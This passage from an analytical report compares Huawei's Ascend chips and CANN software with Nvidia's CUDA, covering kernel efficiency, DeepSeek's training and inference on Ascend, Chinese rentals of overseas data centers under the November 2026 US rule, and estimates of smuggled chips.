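1. The framework checks that the matrices fit together and finds out which chip holds them. If it is an Ascend chip, an adapter called torch_npu passes the operation to CANN.
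2. A compiler looks at the neighboring operations. If the next step applies a simple function to every number in the result, the compiler can merge the two steps, which saves a trip to memory and back.
3. A kernel, a small program for a single operation, does the multiplication on the chip.
4. If the matrices are spread over several chips, each chip computes part of the answer. A communication library then moves the parts between chips and combines them.

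*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these parts in CANN and says its structure is similar to CUDA's. Most of the paper's authors work for Huawei.

A badly written kernel can waste nearly all of a chip's speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers requires 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), which an Ascend 910C could do in about 0.18 milliseconds at its peak rate. A kernel that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would move 275 gigabytes, which would take 86 milliseconds. Reading each matrix only once would take 0.02 milliseconds.

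Good kernels get close to the lower figure by cutting the matrices into tiles. Each tile is small enough to stay next to the arithmetic units, so the chip can use each number many times before replacing it. The kernel also fetches the next tiles while the chip multiplies the current ones. The best tile sizes depend on the chip's several levels of internal memory. Moustafa's *Accelerating Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication with the Ascend AI Core* describes a kernel that tiles at several levels to suit Huawei's design.

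### Why CUDA code doesn't run on Ascend

A model written in plain PyTorch can often move to Ascend with few changes, because Huawei's PyTorch adapter uses Huawei's kernels in place of Nvidia's. But leading developers write many of their own kernels for speed. A compiled CUDA kernel can't run on Ascend, because only Nvidia's chips can execute its instructions. Recompiling it for Ascend doesn't work either, because the source code refers to hardware components that Ascend chips lack or arrange differently.

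For example, DeepSeek wrote the early version of its matrix-multiplication library, DeepGEMM, in CUDA for Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. The main kernel was only about 300 lines long, but it used Hopper's matrix units directly and included a workaround for the precision they lose when adding up 8-bit products. On an Ascend chip, the workaround would be useless and the rest of the code would not run, because the chip lacks Hopper's matrix units.

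The two companies' chips also require different styles of programming. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the chip runs them in thousands of threads on different data. On older Ascend chips, each instruction works on a whole block of numbers, and the programmer has to coordinate separate units for matrix arithmetic, other arithmetic and data transfer. The Ascend 950 can work in both styles. The documentation for Ascend C, CANN's language for writing kernels, introduces the thread style with an operation that is awkward to do in blocks, collecting numbers from scattered places in memory. CUDA kernels still need rewriting for the 950, but less of their logic has to change.

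If a chip has no suitable kernel for an operation, the framework may fall back on slow general-purpose code. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek's V4 model. On launch day, AMD's MI355X was running fallback code and produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's engineers replaced that code with proper kernels and got a faster 4-bit format working, and within 26 days the chip's throughput had risen more than 100-fold.

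### Utilization

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves, directly affects how long training takes. Suppose two chips both have a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second, and two developers each use 10,000 of them for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. With illustrative utilizations of 40% and 25%, the times are:

- At 40%, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finishes in 29 days.
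- At 25%, it does 2.5 × 10¹⁸ and finishes in 46 days.

The second developer would need 16,000 chips to finish in 29 days, and probably more, because utilization tends to fall as a cluster grows. Both clusters are the same size when measured in H100e.

Utilization is much higher for a single kernel than for a whole training run. On one die of the 910C, Zuo and colleagues measured 77 to 83% for 8-bit matrix multiplication. For the attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones, they measured 65%, compared with 67% for DeepSeek's own kernel on Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek later reached up to 99.8% in a 16-bit matrix multiplication on the Ascend 950DT, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026).

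The 99.8% doesn't show that Huawei's software is better than Nvidia's, even though an H100 reaches only 70 to 75% of its published peak in similar tests. A company can get a high percentage by publishing a conservative figure for its chip's peak speed, and Nvidia's chips often can't sustain their top clock speed under full load. DeepSeek also ran its tests on a proof-of-concept kit that isn't publicly available, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*.

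### Training on Ascend

Training is a harder test of software than inference. Thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging results, and one faulty chip or link can stop them all. If each chip hypothetically failed once every five years, a cluster of 6,000 would have a failure about every seven hours. When a chip fails during inference, the company can send users' requests to other chips.

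After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, R2. The Financial Times reported in August that persistent technical problems had forced DeepSeek to train R2 on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei had sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

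The report relied on three unnamed sources and didn't identify a single cause. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software as the weaknesses analysts saw in Ascend. Any of these could ruin a long training run while doing much less harm to inference.

Huawei had already trained a model of similar size on Ascend. Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, reported training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 chips at 30.0% utilization. An earlier setup with about 4,000 chips had managed only 18.9%, so each chip now did 59% more work. Most of the improvement came from handling data better:

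- The software separated traffic within a server from traffic between servers, and sent data while the chips were still calculating.
- It recalculated some intermediate results when they were needed again and moved others temporarily to the server's ordinary memory, which freed space on the chips.
- It predicted which of the model's experts would be busiest and moved them around to even out the load.

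The Pangu Team also designed the model to suit the chip. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and link speeds, which favors models with fewer, wider layers. The team compared about 10,000 designs in a simulator and chose one with 61 layers. An otherwise identical design with 66 layers would have trained nearly 15% more slowly. DeepSeek may have had a harder job if it brought a model designed around Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

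The Pangu run was slow even with better software. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, it would need 117 days, or about 17 million chip-hours, to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. V3 is slightly smaller than the Pangu model, but DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. Each H800 therefore did about six times as much training per hour as each Huawei chip.

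The H800's lead comes mainly from its higher peak speed and its 8-bit mode, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Utilization explains little of the difference. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over DeepSeek's chip-hours, that averages 327 trillion operations a second per chip, or 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out part of the attention arithmetic.

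Huawei measured the 30% itself, and no independent benchmark of training on Ascend is available to check it. Huawei's account of how it trained its newer openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion weights, also lacks an independent check. Huawei says it did all the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, on Ascend 910Bs, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained a far smaller model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend.

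DeepSeek has since returned to Ascend for some training. Huawei says DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of V4 (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). Quartz (2026) reported that the share of V4's training done on Huawei chips was unknown. A research team that includes Huawei also says it completed the post-training of the larger V4-Pro on 910Cs (OODA Loop, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from its main body of text, and usually takes much less computing than that earlier training.

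DeepSeek still plans to use Huawei's chips mainly for inference. It wants to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia but has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei was then providing DeepSeek with capacity equal to about 16,000 chips, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, which is about a twelfth of the Ascend 950s needed and too few for even perfect software to make up the difference.

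### Serving models on Ascend

Ascend chips do better at inference than at training. The 910C reportedly reached 60% of the H100's performance at inference, and early in 2025 the AI engineer Yuchen Jin wrote on X that hand-written kernels raised that figure (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*).

By June, Zuo and colleagues had tuned a CloudMatrix 384 to serve DeepSeek's R1. They used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decoding. The 160 decoding chips contain 320 dies, each holding a single expert. Their comparison figures for the H100 came from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

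| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | 910C as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill (tokens per second per chip) | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| Decoding (tokens per second per chip) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 89% |
| Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | about 1,500 | 1,979 | 76% |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 97% |

The 910C came closer to the H100 than its H100e rating would suggest. This is less surprising for decoding, which depends heavily on memory speed. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the 910C is more efficient than the H100, based on tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed. That measure favors the 910C, which has less arithmetic speed than the H100 but about the same memory speed. Per unit of memory speed, the 910C's decoding output is about 8% lower than the H100's.

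The paper's higher prefill figure, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes the work is divided perfectly evenly among the model's experts. The test conditions also differed. The 910C used 8-bit integers, while Nvidia's chips have an 8-bit floating-point mode, and during decoding each H100 served 128 requests at once, compared with 96 for the 910C. The integer format did little harm to the answers, since R1's scores on 16 tests stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

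The 910C produces much less output when it has to respond faster. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it could handle only eight requests at once and produced 538 tokens a second. Sellers of AI services can therefore quote very different speeds for the same chip.

### DeepSeek's releases for Ascend

DeepSeek kept working on inference for Huawei's chips after the failed training run. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp with support for Ascend and CANN from the first day, according to Tom's Hardware. V4 followed in April 2026. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had tested its method of spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Huawei said its whole range of linked Ascend systems could run V4 for inference within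 hours of the release, according to the South China Morning Post. Cambricon's chips could also run the model on the first day. TrendForce notes that previously only Nvidia had offered first-day support, and other companies were typically months behind.

DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 so it could prepare its software, but didn't offer the same to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. This made little difference to Nvidia's customers. Shan and colleagues found that the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4 on Nvidia's chips as soon as it came out. They also analyzed how V4 ran on Huawei's 950DT at launch, but they benchmarked its speed over the following weeks only on Nvidia and AMD chips.

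In September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its own tools. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices, and DeepEP-Ascend moves tokens between chips that hold different experts. Programs call both in much the same way as the Nvidia versions, so a developer doesn't have to rewrite the code that uses them. DeepSeek also announced full Ascend 950 support for TileLang, a language in which programmers describe what to do with each tile of data and leave much of the scheduling to a compiler.

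DeepSeek then published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models. The first version, released in October, could run on Ascend 950s, but all the published speed tests were on Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. On December 1, DeepSeek released the code it uses on Ascend in its live service. Companies can't run a commercial service with this code alone, because it leaves out the system that stores earlier conversations and the one that balances load between machines, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

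### DeepSeek's live figures

Along with the December code, DeepSeek published figures from its live service during that afternoon's peak. The figures compare the 950DT with an unnamed competitor, both running V4.1 Flash. Industry observers generally take the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
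| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one user (tokens per second) | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

These figures are better evidence than a laboratory test because they come from real traffic and DeepSeek makes neither chip. But DeepSeek has an interest in Ascend's success, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

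Measured by revenue, one 950DT did 37% as much work as the competing chip. If that chip was a GB200, this result falls between the 950DT's relative peak 8-bit speed (20%) and its relative memory speed (50%). In that case, measuring in H100e would understate Huawei's capacity for this kind of work by nearly half.

The workload suited the 950DT because it included little new input, which Huawei's chip is weaker at processing. The average request contained 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of them, leaving about 2,700 new ones. In DeepSeek's tests, the 950DT processed new input (prefill) at 26,030 tokens a second, a third of the Nvidia chip's 77,740, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. A service with fewer repeated inputs would probably need more Ascend chips to replace each Nvidia chip.

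Software changes had considerably improved the 950DT's results. Decoding output per chip rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, and responses became slightly faster, after DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32 and improved several kernels. For decoding, this increased output as much as nearly tripling the number of chips would have. Nvidia's results may have improved too. In October DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 an hour per Nvidia chip, while the competitor's 318 yuan in December is about $47.

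Earlier estimates were less favorable to Huawei. Liang had told investors that one GB300 was equivalent to four Ascend 950s. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* put the ratio at three to five for the closely related B300, using a comparison that favored Nvidia in several ways. The December figures imply a ratio of 2.7, though probably for a slightly weaker Nvidia chip.

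Revenue alone isn't enough for DeepSeek's investors to judge which chip is more profitable. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek gave no figures for chip prices, energy or maintenance. Epoch AI's assumed prices and Huawei's later price increase suggest that a 950DT costs between half and four fifths as much as its Nvidia competitor. At those prices, it would earn 46 to 74% as much revenue per dollar spent on chips. The 950DT can still be a good purchase for a company that can't legally buy the Nvidia chip.

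### Will CUDA keep its lead?

Nvidia's advantage comes partly from how many people know CUDA and how much code they have written for it. Leading AI companies also push Nvidia's chips to their limits, which exposes problems that Nvidia can fix in its software or its next chip. Epoch AI considers this feedback a large part of Nvidia's advantage.

Outside programmers' work can matter more than Nvidia's own. When V4 came out, TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for serving models, had a kernel that worked only for models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, and V4 Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that blocked V4 Pro, after which the program ran but produced nonsense. Shan and colleagues eventually fixed the kernel themselves. Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang in the meantime, but Ascend users have fewer alternatives.

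Huawei eases the move from CUDA by sending engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help convert their code, but that is harder to do for thousands of smaller companies. TechRadar quotes a Huawei researcher who called Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use with CANN, and a Chinese developer who described working with the 910B as "a road full of pitfalls".

DeepSeek's new tools don't help most owners of Huawei chips. Both DeepGEMM-Ascend and DeepEP-Ascend require an Ascend 950, but the roughly 900,000 chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 were older models. It is too early to judge the tools' popularity. Shortly after its release, DeepGEMM-Ascend had 515 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version, but new projects always start with few stars.

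Still, moving away from CUDA is getting easier. Huawei made CANN open source in 2025, so outside programmers can now find and fix faults. CANN's library of matrix-multiplication templates, which Huawei opened that September, lets them adapt a working kernel instead of writing one from scratch. Triton, a kernel language from OpenAI that many PyTorch developers use, also has a version for Ascend. TileLang works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but on Huawei's it still needs CANN, according to installation instructions from its developers, tile-ai.

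Liang argues that CUDA matters less because AI can now write much of the code that developers need. That seems right, since Nvidia's lead consists largely of accumulated programming work, which automation makes easier to reproduce. He also said DeepSeek had bypassed Nvidia's software environment with a TileLang compiler when it trained V3, but this example is weaker, because TileLang became public only after V3 came out and DeepSeek wrote its early matrix library in CUDA.

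Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to do this work. A company with too few chips of any kind gains far more from spending months on Huawei's software than one that can buy as many Nvidia chips as it wants. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage probably encouraged many of the efficiency methods that Chinese laboratories have published. Liu Dingding, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, expects smaller Chinese companies to save much of the cost of moving to Ascend by using DeepSeek's code.

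Epoch AI thinks Huawei could build the same kind of feedback with Chinese laboratories that Nvidia has with American ones, but it finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. DeepInfer supports both companies' chips, so DeepSeek can switch between them as supplies and prices change.

### Chip-design software

Huawei also needs software to design its chips, and American companies dominate that market as well. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. They also simulate the circuit and check it against the foundry's rules, since a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months. The main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned company based in Oregon.

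The US government cut Huawei off from American design software and updates when it blacklisted the company in 2019. In August 2022 it added controls on software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced new processes. In late May 2025, the Commerce Department told all three suppliers that they needed licenses to sell design software to China. It dropped that requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports.

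The broad restriction lasted only about five weeks, too short to show how much damage a permanent one would do. Designers can keep using software they have installed, but they need updated tools and data for each new manufacturing process. Huawei said in 2023 that it had worked with Chinese companies to develop tools for 14-nanometer and older processes. It has since released new chips made with SMIC's 7-nanometer-class processes, so limited access to design software has evidently not stopped it. Chinese designers that still rely on Synopsys and Cadence would have more to lose from another ban.

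## Rented, smuggled and licensed American chips

Huawei's chips provide only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. According to Hindustan Times, IFP estimates that nearly a quarter of China's supply in late 2026 comes from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The US government can do little to change SMIC's output quickly, but it can decide within weeks whether a data center in Malaysia gets more Nvidia chips. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies.

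### The data centers in Johor

Most of the rented chips that analysts can locate are in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Data center companies there buy and install the servers, and customers send their data and software over the internet without owning or receiving any chips.

ChinaTalk found in Epoch AI's site data that three Johor sites hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of the sites, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, roughly 80% of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

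Operators rarely name their tenants. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk believes the customer is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Tencent reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle canceled the lease in early November after US officials raised concerns.

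According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of it for five to seven years. Carnegie described these rentals as perfectly legal.

The legality of these rentals depended on an ambiguous export rule. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that only rents it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised that selling computing as a service fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user.

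A Chinese company needed a license to own advanced chips in Malaysia but not to rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in May 2026 that ownership still required a license, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the bureau returned the applications without acting on them. Each H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so approval would have roughly doubled the compute China uses abroad.

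Rented chips matter most for training. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train frontier models. They provide roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The rented chips also include newer generations. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

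### What the November 2026 rule requires

The bureau released its new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (speed multiplied by bits):

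1,979 × 8 = 15,832 for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Just over four of Nvidia's NVL72 racks would reach the limit. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s, so a cluster at the limit, with 758 H800s, could have trained it in about five months. But DeepSeek's chief executive thinks the largest models need 50,000 GB300s, which is more than 160 times the limit. The limit is also low enough to cover large inference services.

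The rule covers companies headquartered in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. It also covers customers that train or provide models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center operator won't answer questions about its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a license. Data centers that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

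ChinaTalk reads the rule as not covering data centers in the United States, which would still let a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia. It expects the government to clarify this.

Operators that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. The bureau will decide case by case and hasn't published criteria. A growing data center business can hardly do without more American chips, so it has a strong reason to comply, though an operator that wanted no more of them might ignore the threat.

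The rule also requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau considers the risk of smuggling from these countries unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

#### The exception for recommendation systems

The limit doesn't apply to computing that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommendation systems. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same national security threat. The exception covers systems that rank, filter or suggest things, but not systems that generate them.

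This could matter a lot in Johor, where ByteDance is probably the largest tenant. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". A strict reading should exempt far less. Nick Corvino's estimate of computing demand, written for ChinaTalk, allotted only 30,000 H100e to all of China's recommendation systems. ByteDance also serves TikTok users abroad, but even ten times that amount would be less than half of what the Johor and Batam sites added in 2026. The bureau would still have to find out how the chips are being used, and companies can quickly switch them from ranking videos to training models.

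#### The change for foundries

Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. Foundries such as TSMC already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. According to ChinaTalk, one way to show this was for foundries and packaging companies to certify Chinese designers' chips on their own, without a license. The new rule no longer allows this.

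Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a foundry now needs a license for certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Only designers based in Taiwan or a list of favored countries can become authorized, a restriction that also affects Israeli companies. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Nobody knows how many Chinese AI chips came from these foundries, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the rule's effect leaves them out.

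#### The bureau's claim about past rentals

The bureau now maintains that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. A data center operator could use both the advice and the support for the bill against the bureau in court. Meanwhile, the risk of penalties for old contracts gives operators another reason to drop their Chinese customers.

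### How much the rule could delay China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If the rule causes Chinese companies to reach some level of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including clusters abroad.

For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the model gives a delay of slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline estimate is six months, which implies that the rule would stop about half of the rented compute. How much it stops depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licenses the bureau refuses and how much compute Chinese companies get through intermediaries anyway. With invented figures, if the rule covers 95% of rented compute, the bureau refuses licenses for 80% of that, and 30% of the refused amount leaks through,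 the rule stops 53%:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53

A simpler calculation gives a similar delay. If China's frontier compute doubles every year and suddenly falls by a third, it must grow by half to recover, which takes about seven months (2^(7/12) ≈ 1.5). ChinaTalk's model implies a delay of about a year if the rule stopped all rentals. The longer delay makes sense if rentals would otherwise have grown faster than China's other sources, as IFP expected for 2027.

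The rule has already led bankers to reconsider whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to rent to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". VOA reports that Zhipu and Moonshot may have to delay their next flagship models.

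Nvidia had tried a much weaker limit earlier in November. It told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that limit, a large enough data center could have rented tens of thousands of chips to a Chinese developer.

Chinese companies are looking for compute in other countries, but industry insiders told Hindustan Times that clusters big enough to train new models will be hard to find. Enforcement is the larger uncertainty, since the Commerce Department still has to decide which licenses to grant and which operators to punish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule.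 WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because they usually leave a public trace only when somebody gets caught. The estimates differ enormously in what they try to measure:

| Source | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
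| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, estimated total | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, public allegations only | Through 2025 | 157,000 | 282,000 |
| C4ADS, chips traced in documents | 2023 to January 2026 | Roughly 500 | Roughly 500 or fewer |

The ranges in brackets are 90% ranges.

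#### How the estimates work

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulated two kinds of smuggling, small purchases through resellers and large ones through cloud companies acting as fronts. It based the likely number and size of deals on news reports. To check the result, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. That is close to the simulation's median estimate of 140,000, but it is only weak support because sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

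Epoch AI estimated the computing power of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, according to court documents and news reports. These total about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of cases, so it scales the total up, then reduces it to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the result most. Epoch AI allows for rates from 10% to 80%, and the total at 10% would be eight times the total at 80%.

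The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that users obtained without a seller. This method gives 700,000 H100e through 2025.

Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods, which produced the final median of 660,000 and a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified only if the methods have different sources of error. Both rely heavily on newspaper investigations, some of which may describe the same chips, so the range should probably be wider.

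Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the documented total. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, but the shipments they specifically describe as going to China were worth about $510 million, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* emphasizes. Other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did. Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only 86,000, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. Both cases were still unproven when Epoch AI made its estimate.

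Epoch AI's total includes 23% more chips than ChinaTalk's but 47% more computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes faster chips. It thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

#### Evidence from documents and trade data

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, could identify very few chips. It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries. At $28,000 a chip, that would be about 480 chips.

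The C4ADS total is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's, but the two don't conflict, because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in documents, and smugglers have little reason to name them. The C4ADS findings confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, including some with defense ties, but can't show how many chips get there.

Customs data suggest much larger quantities. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs agencies sometimes classify the same shipment differently, and not every server contains restricted chips, so smuggling may not account for the whole difference.

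Smuggling cases can also take years to become public. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with helping to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. If most were H100 servers, they held around 12,000 chips, more than in any case on Epoch AI's April list except Supermicro and Megaspeed. This supports Epoch AI's assumption that the list of known cases is far from complete.

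SemiAnalysis has the highest estimate, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million B200s by counting only the chips' own power. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or more than four fifths of IFP's total for China from every source, which is hard to believe. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the servers and the network, and the hardware is as efficient as that in Colossus 2, the total is about 1.8 million H100e. Older chips would lower that total further. SemiAnalysis hasn't published the number of chips behind its estimate.

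Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that IFP assumed smugglers would bring 276,000 chips into China in 2026 alone, or 4% of planned American production. That number matches 4% of IFP's forecast for American production in B300-equivalents. If the number is in that unit, this assumption implies that China would get more computing power from smugglers than from Huawei, whose output IFP put at no more than 160,000.

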